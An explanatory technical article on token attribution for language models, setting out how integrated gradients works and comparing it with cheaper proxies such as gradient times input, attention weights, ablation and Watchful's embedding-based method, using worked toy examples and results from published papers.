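# Cheap proxies for token attribution in language models, compared with integrated gradients

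## What token attribution measures and how integrated gradients computes it

Token attribution gives each token in a language model's prompt a number for how much it influenced a chosen output. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it reads and writes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used similar scores for whole sentences to check statements in a model's answers, cut irrelevant text from long prompts, and find text that an attacker had planted in them.

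A standard way to compute the scores is integrated gradients (IG), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced for neural networks in general. It needs access to the model's internals and dozens of runs of the model for each prompt. The other direct approach is ablation, which means removing or masking part of the prompt and measuring how the output changes. Ablation takes a lot of compute when the prompt is long. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed proxies, which need less compute and produce scores to use in place of those from IG or ablation. Some proxies use a single gradient or the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Others use embeddings, a trained predictor or a smaller model.

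"Influence" here means cause. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that led the model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and asserts something false, the sentence caused the assertion but doesn't support it. IG and its proxies are meant to measure contributive attribution.

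### A prompt and its target

A tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, runs Meta's Llama 2 chat model on an unfinished prompt. The prompt says that Dave lives in "Palm Coast, FL" and is a lawyer, then ends with "His personal interests include". Captum splits it into 18 tokens, not counting the start-of-text marker. Some tokens are only parts of words. For example, "Palm" becomes "Pal" and "m".

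The model first looks up a token embedding for each token, a vector of several thousand numbers. Its layers transform these vectors, and at the last position it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token coming next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the logit of token t, by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

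An attribution explains one number, the target. For Dave's prompt, the target might be the logit of "golf" as the next token, the log-probability of "golf", or the log-probability of a full response. These choices can give different scores. A prompt token that raises the logits of "golf" and "tennis" equally raises the probability of "golf" less than if it raised the logit of "golf" alone. The target can also be text that the model would not have written. The tutorial's model continued the prompt with travel, golf and hiking, but the tutorial explains a different response, "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family". That response has 15 tokens, so the full set of scores is a 15 by 18 grid, with one row for each output token.

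IG is computed from gradients. For every number in every token embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the target changes when that number moves slightly. A forward pass runs the model on the input, and a backward pass then computes the whole gradient at once. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient there gives x no credit for the rise, even though x alone produced it.

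### Integrated gradients

IG uses the average slope along a path in place of the slope at one point. The path starts at a baseline input x′, an uninformative stand-in for the prompt, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. For text, x is the full list of numbers in all the token embeddings, so every token fades in at the same time. The attribution of the i-th number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

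where F is the target and α runs from 0 at the baseline input to 1 at the real one. In the one-variable example the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, the distance travelled is 2, and x receives 1, the full change.

That result is an instance of completeness, the property that makes IG scores easy to interpret. By the chain rule, a small step dα along the path changes F by the sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ × dα. Adding up the steps gives

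Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

Suppose a response has log-probability −40 at the baseline input and −12 with the real prompt. The scores then add up to 28, and a token with a score of 7 accounts for a quarter of the rise. Tokens that made the response less likely have negative scores. Scores from newer methods also add up to a change in log-probability, but from a different starting point. For example, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns signed scores that add up to the measured change in a response's log-probability when the context tokens under study are masked.

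The formula gives a score for each number in an embedding, so each token gets thousands of scores. The usual way to get one score per token is to add them, which preserves completeness and is what Captum does in its code for language models. *AD-KD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that positive and negative scores within one embedding cancel when added, so it uses the length of the vector of scores instead, after dropping the smallest entries for the larger of its two models. A length is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output, and the lengths no longer sum to the change in output. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds the scores first and then takes the absolute value of each token's total, because a token with a negative score may belong to a wrong turn that the reasoning needed. Two sets of token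 scores that are both called integrated gradients can therefore differ because of how they were combined, even before a proxy is compared with them.

Integrated gradients also requires a choice of baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero vector represents the least important word possible. Wu and colleagues use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that usually has no effect on the prediction. Both choices are open to the objection in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) that points partway along a straight line do not correspond to actual words.

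Sundararajan and colleagues justified the integrated gradients formula with axioms, after failing to find an experiment that could separate the faults of an attribution method from the quirks of the model or the strangeness of altered inputs. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get equal scores if they compute the same function, even if they compute it differently. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions equal the same weighted sum of each function's scores. Another axiom requires a score of zero for any input on which the function does not depend. Integrating along a curved path from baseline to input also satisfies these axioms, and the argument for using the straight path is that it treats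 interchangeable inputs alike.

Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies replacement theorems, one of which shows that IG is the only method satisfying linearity, completeness, the zero-score axiom and symmetric monotonicity. These theorems justify the formula for a given baseline input and target, but they do not imply that a token's score equals the effect of deleting it.

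No one can solve the integral exactly for a real model, so in practice IG is a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

With m = 1 and a baseline input of zeros, this reduces to gradient times input, one of the proxies that need the least computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. By completeness, the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so a user can compare the two and take more steps if they differ too much. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives a default of 50 steps, placed by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which is more accurate than even spacing, and the function can return the remaining gap as a "convergence delta". Google Cloud also suggests starting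 at 50 and raising the number until the gap is acceptable. A small gap shows that the approximation is close to the integral, but it isn't evidence that the baseline input was a good one.

### Two toy functions

IG and ablation can give different answers and both be correct. As an example, the variables a and b each represent a token, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, so the prompt is (1,1) and the baseline input is (0,0). The function F = ab equals 1 only when both tokens are present, while F = a + b − ab equals 1 when at least one is.

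| | F = ab | F = a + b − ab |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0) and at (1,1) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Slope for a, and for b, at the point (α, α) | α | 1 − α |
| IG score of a, and of b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in output on removing a alone, or b alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two removal effects | 2 | 0 |

In the first function, the slope for a is b, which equals α along the path, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5. In the second function, the slope for a is 1 − b, and the integral of 1 − α is also 0.5. A sum with 50 evenly spaced steps gives 0.51 and 0.49 instead, so the totals are 1.02 and 0.98 instead of 1. The completeness check detects this kind of error.

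IG assigns the same scores to both functions, since in both the output rises by 1 and the two inputs play equal parts. Ablation distinguishes the functions, but its scores sum to 2 for one and 0 for the other. Ablation measures how the output changes when one token is removed and the others stay in place, while IG divides up the total change in output as all the tokens are introduced together. Ablation is the better choice for finding out whether deleting a sentence will alter an answer. It is not useful for finding every source that fed into the answer, because it can give both copies of a duplicated source a score of zero.

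IG is also not the only defensible way to attribute a change in output. For F = min(a, b) with the input at (1, 3), IG gives the whole change of 1 to a, because a is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each input 0.5. Removing either input changes the output by 1, so scoring by removal gives each input 1. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley-Shubik and concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

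The "either is enough" case is common in language. In Captum's example about Dave, if the model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, deleting either fact alone may not change the probability of "golf", but deleting both lowers it. The second source of a fact may also be outside the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page stating that a command works in version 1.x of the pandas software library. If the model already knows this from training, removing the page changes little, so the page gets a low score although it supports the answer. The paper compares the rankings that four ablation-based methods produced before and after training a model on the relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

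IG does not solve that version of the problem. If b is knowledge in the model's weights, it stays at 1 along the whole path, so F equals 1 regardless of the value of a, and the IG score of a is also zero.

Ablation also needs a baseline, because something has to replace the missing text. Deleting "Dave" leaves a sentence without a subject, so the measured effect mixes the model's reaction to broken text with its reaction to the lost information. To avoid this, the tutorial substitutes other plausible values, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" raised the probability of golf and lowered that of hiking. Scores computed against an empty string measure a different effect, so anyone reporting a removal effect should state what replaced the text.

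### Counting passes

Compute can be measured in forward and backward passes, a count that does not depend on the hardware. Each step of IG takes one of each, so with 50 steps, a single map for a whole response takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The response's length does not change this count, because one forward pass over the prompt and the finished response gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens. The sum of their log-probabilities is the target, and one backward pass computes its gradient.

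Separate maps for each output token lose this economy, since each is a new target with its own gradients.

| Calculation | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient, one map for a whole response | 1 | 1 |
| IG with 50 steps, one map for a whole response | 50 | 50 |
| IG with 50 steps, separate maps for 100 output tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removing each of n prompt tokens in turn | n | 0 |

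Removal needs one more forward pass, on the intact prompt, for comparison. Its n passes yield both a map for the whole response and a separate map for each output token, because each pass computes the probabilities of all the output tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) counts passes the same way for models that read images. By its count, attributing 2,000 tokens of reasoning to 50 image regions takes 50 forward passes with ablation, but one forward and one backward pass with a gradient of the combined target.

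Whether removal or IG takes less compute depends largely on the length of the prompt. For Dave's 18 prompt tokens, removal takes 19 forward passes. Captum's code runs IG once per output token and adds the rows to get the map for the response, so at the default setting the 15-token response takes 750 forward and 750 backward passes. By linearity, one run on the summed log-probability would give the same map with 50 of each. For a 10,000-token prompt, IG can take less compute, because removal needs 10,000 removals while a single IG run needs 50 steps. Scoring sentences instead of tokens narrows this gap. In one example from the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored a context of 98 sentences with 32 forward passes by deleting random subsets of sentences and fitting a linear model to the results.

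*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, and the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens, even when the target is their joint log-probability.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time, because the steps of IG do not depend on one another and a machine with enough memory can run many at once. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports average times per film review on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 6.45 seconds for IG, 0.63 for gradient times input, 0.31 for attention weights, and 17.5 for ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces tokens and reruns the model. Gradients also require the model's weights and extra memory for the backward pass, while removing tokens works on any model whose provider reports the probability of a given response.

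### Agreement and faithfulness

A proxy can be judged by its agreement with IG, meaning how closely its scores match IG's on the same prompt, or by its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model relies on. Faithfulness tests usually remove text and measure how the output changes. A proxy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For the toy function F = a + b − ab, a proxy that scores both tokens zero correctly predicts that removing either token alone leaves the output unchanged, but IG gives both tokens nonzero scores.

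Pearson correlation is a common measure of agreement. For proxy scores pᵢ and IG scores gᵢ, with means p̄ and ḡ,

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²].

Pearson correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1 and ignores differences of scale, so a proxy can correlate perfectly with IG without satisfying completeness. One large score can also dominate it. For example, if four tokens have IG scores of 4, 1, 0 and −1 and a proxy gives them 4, 1, 0 and 1, r is still 0.89, even though the proxy has the wrong sign for the only token that lowered the output. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, which limits the effect of a single large score.

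Many papers measure faithfulness with the metrics from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label on input x, and let r be the set of highest-scored tokens.

- Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r). Higher is better: taking away the important tokens should hurt.
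- Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r alone). Lower is better: the important tokens should carry the prediction by themselves.
- The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages either measure over several sizes of r. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and the average includes a zero for removing nothing. If the probability falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, the AOPC comprehensiveness is 1.32 / 6 = 0.22.

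Sanyal and Ren add a log-odds score, which is the average change in the log-probability of the predicted label after masking the top tokens. A more negative score is better.

These numbers depend on the prompt as well as the method. Suppose r holds one of the two toy tokens, and let F stand in for the probability. If F = ab, comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible, and sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible. If F = a + b − ab, both are 0, so comprehensiveness is poor and sufficiency is good. Ranking the tokens differently would not change these values. The numbers are therefore informative only for comparing methods on the same prompts and the same model, and those comparisons need random scores as a baseline. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for simple gradients and 0.187 for LIME,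 which fits a simple model to the effects of many perturbations.

The same experiment shows why agreement with human judgement is a poor substitute for measuring how tokens affect the prediction. Attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the evidence people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing the tokens LIME ranked highest damaged the prediction more than removing those that attention ranked highest. DeYoung and colleagues call scores that agree with human judgement plausible, as opposed to faithful.

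For generated text, which has no label, the ContextCite paper and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) use two measures based on the probability of the response. The top-k drop is the log-probability of the response given the full prompt, minus its log-probability when the k highest-scored pieces are removed. When k = 1, scoring each piece by removing it alone is by definition the best possible method. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It is the Spearman correlation, across random deletions of pieces, between the summed scores of the remaining pieces and the actual probability of the response.

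Because the LDS deletes several pieces at once, it can rate IG above single removals. Across the four ways to keep or delete the two toy tokens, IG's scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give an LDS of 0.82 for either toy function. Single-removal scores do equally well on F = ab. On F = a + b − ab, both single-removal scores are zero, so the predicted output is the same for every deletion and the correlation is undefined.

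Both measures still treat the effect of removing tokens as the true measure of their importance. Trinh and colleagues point out that they therefore cannot detect when a method gives a low score to supporting text whose content the model already knows, since removing that text changes little. The measures can also contradict one another. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding that the explanations that score best on another measure, the fraction of important tokens one must remove to flip the model's decision, may have the worst sufficiency.

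## Whether integrated gradients is a sound yardstick for language models

Agreement with integrated gradients (IG) is evidence for a proxy only if IG's own scores are good. The axioms behind IG justify its formula for a given baseline input, but they don't determine which baseline to use, and they hold even if the model behaves oddly on inputs between the baseline and the prompt.

### The choice of baseline input

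The usual baselines for text are a vector of zeros, the padding token, the mask token and the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. Neither the zero vector nor the mean is the embedding of any token, and the mean lies closer to some tokens than to others. The padding token's embedding may carry a meaning. In Qwen models, for example, the padding token doubles as the end-of-text marker, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues note in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026). The mask token exists only in models trained on text in which it replaces some of the words.

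*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) warns that the quality of IG's scores can vary with the choice of baseline input. The rows below show how, using the toy function F = ab. The prompt is always (1,1), and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline input | IG score of a | IG score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

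In the second row, the baseline starts a at half its final value, so a changes by only 0.5. Its slope is b, which averages 0.5 along the path, so its score is 0.25. b changes by the full 1, and its slope is a, which averages 0.75, so its score is 0.75. b now scores three times as much as a, although the model and the prompt are the same as in the first row. All three sets of scores pass the completeness check.

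Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any token whose embedding equals the baseline, because the formula multiplies the token's gradient by its distance from the baseline. For example, Qwen models use the end-of-text marker for padding, so if the padding embedding is the baseline, an end-of-text marker in the prompt will always score zero, whatever effect it has on the output.

### A baseline that the model has learned

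Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn by predicting each token from the real tokens before it. Ordinary training therefore never gives the model a position that stands for missing information, so any baseline input is a guess at what such a position would look like.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the baseline into training instead. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. During training, each token has probability t of being replaced with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. Since t ranges from 0 to 1, the training inputs range from intact text to sequences made up entirely of masks. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model thereby learns a representation of "no information at this position", so an input with masked tokens is like those it was trained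 on.

This is a good argument for using the mask as the baseline input, and for using it in ablation, where every token is either real or masked. It doesn't cover the rest of IG's path. Halfway along, each embedding is an average of a word and a mask, and training never included such averages. The approach also requires a model trained with a mask. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. However, explaining an existing autoregressive model this way would require further training to give it a mask.

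### Points on the path that match no word

Sanyal and Ren illustrate the problem with the word "good" in "the movie was good!". IG moves its embedding in a straight line from the padding embedding to "good", and the points in between may not be near any word. The model learned to process the embeddings of actual words, so its gradients at those points may be a poor guide to how it reads text. Sanyal and Ren measure the problem by averaging the distance from each point on the path to the nearest word in the vocabulary.

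Their remedy in 2021, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), bends the path so that it passes close to words. For each word in the input, with embedding w and baseline w′, DIG builds the path backwards from w:

1. Among the nearest neighbours of w in the vocabulary, choose an "anchor" word.
2. Keep each number in the anchor's embedding that lies between the corresponding numbers in w and w′. Replace every other number with w − (w − w′)/m, where m is the number of steps.
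3. Use the result as a point on the path, then repeat the search from the anchor.

For example, let w = (4, 2), w′ = (0, 0) and m = 10, with an anchor at (3, 5). The 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 5 lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 replaces it, and the path passes through (3, 1.8). The replacement keeps every number moving in one direction between baseline and word, which Sanyal and Ren require for approximating the integral by a sum:

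DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

Here xᵏ is the k-th point on the path. The exact integral still satisfies completeness. The greedy version of DIG uses the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment as the anchor, and the other version, MaxCount, uses the neighbour with the most numbers already in range.

Sanyal and Ren tested IG and DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using each model to classify film reviews from three datasets as positive or negative. On DistilBERT with short reviews, greedy DIG reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. They report that DIG did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, where IG had a comprehensiveness of 0.226 against 0.198 for greedy DIG, even though IG's path was further from the nearest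 word.

Keeping the path close to real words does not by itself make the scores faithful. The MaxCount version of DIG had a path closer to words than the greedy version in all nine combinations, but the greedy version had better comprehensiveness in eight of them, possibly because DIG moves each word separately, so points along the path are strings of near-words that need not form a sentence. On BERT, gradient times input, which follows no path, had better sufficiency than IG and both versions of DIG on all three datasets.

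### Early tokens and the attention sink

Liu and colleagues found a different distortion in a newer, autoregressive model, Llama 3.2 1B. In their example, the model predicts that the person described in the prompt is a "liberal". Scores from a single gradient at the real prompt highlight the word "Columbia". IG with a zero baseline and 20 steps instead gives disproportionately high scores to the tokens at the start of the prompt, which obscures "Columbia".

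To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined the gradients at separate points on the path. Close to the real prompt, the gradients matched the single-gradient scores. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. About 1 per cent of the way from the baseline, the gradients were concentrated on the first tokens and fell off roughly exponentially with position. These gradients were also large, and because IG weights every step equally, they dominated the total.

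Liu and colleagues blame the attention sink. At each position in the text, an attention head spreads weight over the tokens so far, and a softmax makes those weights add up to 1. When no earlier token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and in trained models much of it goes to the first few tokens, which every later position can see. These tokens are the attention sink. Near a zero baseline, the embeddings contain almost no information that a head could use to pick out a relevant token, so much of the influence on the output runs through the first positions.

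The gradients near the baseline are probably large for a separate reason. Llama models divide each vector by its root-mean-square size before passing it to an attention or feed-forward block. The same small change therefore has a much larger effect on a very short vector than on a long one, and all the embeddings are very short near a baseline of zeros.

The completeness check would not detect this problem, and using more steps would not fix it, because the integral itself includes the distorted part of the path.

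Liu and colleagues conclude that IG "performs poorly for LLMs", but one worked example is not enough to support that conclusion. They also scored each token by the length of its vector of scores. Adding the scores instead might have cancelled some of the excess. Attention sinks can also affect methods that use a single gradient. One of the paper's own methods gives raised scores to early tokens when Llama continues a random series of numbers, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the same cause.

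### Evidence from steering

Nguyen and colleagues used IG in their method, GrAInS, and found it better than the other gradient methods they tried. GrAInS steers a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activations. It applies IG, with only five steps, to the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred response, such as a truthful answer, and a response to avoid. This identifies the three tokens that most favour each response. GrAInS then replaces these tokens with the baseline, records how the activations change, and extracts a common direction from 50 examples.

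Nguyen and colleagues compared attribution methods by changing only how their procedure selected tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a given text (FaithEval). SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

| Tokens selected by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
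|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| One gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

IG's average is 4.4 points above a single gradient's but only 1.6 above SmoothGrad's, and SmoothGrad was slightly better on FaithEval. These figures measure how useful the selected tokens are for steering, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Even randomly chosen tokens raised the average by 2.7 points. A more direct test was to remove tokens from TruthfulQA prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The signs of the highest and lowest IG scores were informative in this test, since removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the models' preference for the better response, while removing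 those with the most positive scores reduced it.

Using the difference between two responses' log-probabilities as the target may have helped. IG is linear, so the scores for this target are the scores for one response's log-probability minus the scores for the other's. If an attention sink adds the same amount to an early token's score for both responses, that amount cancels out.

### Evidence from removing tokens

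*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested the faithfulness of integrated gradients on six language models by replacing tokens with zero vectors and tracking the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the area under the probability curve as the highest-scored tokens are removed, so lower is better. Recovery is the area under the curve when only the highest-scored tokens are kept, so higher is better. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

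Layer-wise target propagation (LTP), the paper's own method, starts from the output vector for the target token and carries it back to the input through a simplified, linear version of each layer. It takes one forward and one backward pass. "Mean attention" is the average attention weight that the last token gives to each earlier one. Known 1000 contains factual statements to complete, SQuAD contains questions about a paragraph, and IMDb contains film reviews. The table shows some of the totals.

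| Model and dataset | Random | Gradient times input | IG | Mean attention | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Known 1000 | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 | 19.21 | 28.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SQuAD | 1.75 | 29.15 | 61.61 | 72.40 | 74.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IMDb | 1.49 | 1.69 | 11.12 | 11.53 | 30.17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Known 1000 | 6.71 | 11.87 | 28.42 | 23.66 | 36.07 |
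| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SQuAD | 1.11 | 1.17 | 8.60 | 79.86 | 81.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Known 1000 | 9.79 | 5.40 | 9.10 | 21.01 | 31.03 |

IG had a higher total than the plain gradient and gradient times input in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, which covered six models. That supports treating it as the best of the three gradient methods. But mean attention, which needs no gradients, beat IG in eleven of the twelve combinations, and LTP beat it in all of them. IG's quality also varied widely between models. On SQuAD it was useful for Llama-3.1-8B, close to useless for Qwen3-4B, and slightly worse than random scores for Qwen2.5-32B.

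Jantsch and colleagues do not state which baseline input they used for IG, how many steps they used, or how they combined the scores within each embedding. IG might have done better with a different setup. These choices may also explain why Liu and colleagues got a different ranking, with gradient times input matching or beating IG on nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

The removal tests have a baseline problem too, since a zero vector is as unlike the model's normal inputs in a test as it is on IG's path. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the results. The effect can be large. When Liu and colleagues removed the tokens that IG ranked highest for Gemma-3 4B, the damage score was 1.50 with zero vectors and 0.51 with padding embeddings.

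### Evidence from text classifiers

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compares IG with a method that treats a model's internal activations as a series that changes from token to token. The method uses a technique from fluid mechanics to break the series into a few dominant patterns, then scores each token by how strongly the change in activations at that token matches those patterns. The researchers trained three models, from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, to classify product reviews, hateful posts and fake news.

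In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 read the text and decided which words were important. IG recovered fewer of these words than DMDIntel for every model and dataset. With Llama on fake news, for instance, IG's top ten tokens included 60 per cent of them, against 76 per cent for DMDIntel. Because the important words came from GPT-4.1's reading, the comparison measures whether the attributions are plausible to a reader, not whether they are faithful to the model being explained.

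A second experiment did measure faithfulness, by masking the highest-scored tokens with whitespace and recording how far the classifier's accuracy fell. A larger fall indicates more faithful scores. The third method, PCA, differs from DMDIntel only in that it finds the dominant patterns with principal component analysis, which ignores token order.

| Model | Text | IG | PCA | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
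| Llama-3.2-3B | Negative reviews | 12.18 | 13.68 | 12.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Positive reviews | 15.17 | 18.67 | 19.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hateful posts | 50.66 | 56.88 | 45.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative reviews | 15.77 | 12.68 | 10.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | Positive reviews | 19.07 | 26.15 | 25.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hateful posts | 57.01 | 47.75 | 44.31 |
| Mistral-7B | Negative reviews | 26.75 | 19.76 | 17.76 |
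| Mistral-7B | Positive reviews | 8.48 | 20.26 | 21.66 |
| Mistral-7B | Hateful posts | 34.79 | 51.19 | 44.53 |

Joshi and colleagues write that DMDIntel consistently ranks first or second, but on accuracy it comes last in four of the nine rows. IG comes first in three rows, second in one and last in five. For Mistral, IG is the best method on negative reviews and by far the worst on positive ones, even though the task is the same. The comparison also lacks random scores as a control.

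### What agreement with IG can show

A proxy that disagrees with IG may be more faithful than IG. On Qwen3-4B with SQuAD, mean attention did better than IG, scoring 79.86 to IG's 8.60, so agreement with IG would have been a poor way to judge mean attention in that setting.

A proxy can also agree with IG because it reproduces IG's errors. Suppose IG gives four tokens scores of 10, 0, 1 and 3, and the first token's score comes from an attention sink. A proxy that gives them 10, 3, 1 and 0 has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with IG, even though it ranks the last three tokens in the opposite order. Without the first token, the correlation is −0.93. A predictor trained to imitate IG would also learn to give the first token a high score.

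A proxy's agreement with IG is therefore most informative when IG has clearly outperformed random scores in a removal test on the same model and the same kind of text. Any agreement figure also needs to be reported with IG's baseline input, number of steps and rule for combining the scores within each embedding.

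## Embedding the prompt with each word removed: Watchful and VISTA

People who use a language model through a company's API usually cannot run integrated gradients (IG) on it because they do not have its weights. Some of these companies also sell access to an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, its text embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. In 2023 Watchful, a start-up, proposed using these vectors to estimate which tokens of a prompt matter most. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that took over Watchful's team and technology in April 2024, now publishes Watchful's account of its experiment as *A surprisingly effective way to estimate token importance in LLM prompts*.

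### The algorithm

Watchful's method removes one token at a time, as ablation does, but measures the effect on the prompt's embedding instead of the model's output.

1. Compute the embedding v of the full prompt.
2. Delete token i and compute the embedding v₋ᵢ of the remaining text.
3. Give the token the score sᵢ = 1 − cos(v, v₋ᵢ).
4. Put the token back and repeat for the next one.

The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v||w|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose deleting "lawyer" from the prompt about Dave gives a cosine of 0.96, and deleting "and" gives 0.995. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives scores of 0.04 and 0.005, so "lawyer" counts as eight times as important. No score can be negative, so the method cannot show that a token made an output less likely.

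Watchful hypothesized that a prompt's embedding reflects how a language model interprets the prompt, as long as the embedding model and the language model have similar architectures. It conceded that it had no rigorous definition of "similar" and knew very little about the architecture of OpenAI's ada-002, one of the embedding models it used.

### Agreement with IG on five prompts

Watchful compared its scores with IG scores for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights. It took the embeddings from GPT-2 in one set-up and from ada-002 in the other. It used five prompts, intended to be increasingly ambiguous. Prompts 1 and 2 set mechanical tasks and supply the context. Prompt 3 is long and includes several worked examples. Prompts 4 and 5 have fewer examples and more open-ended tasks.

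The table gives Watchful's figures for three of the prompts. The last column is the squared Pearson correlation, the share of the variation in IG scores that a straight-line fit to the proxy accounts for.

| Prompt | Tokens | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 0.789 | 0.852 | 62% |
| 3 | 410 | 0.643 | 0.746 | 41% |
| 5 | 88 | 0.295 | 0.55 | 9% |

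The cosine column overstates the agreement because two lists of non-negative numbers have a high cosine even if they are unrelated. If the entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average product of two entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine of two long lists is about 0.75, close to prompt 3's score of 0.746. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean first, so it is close to zero for unrelated lists.

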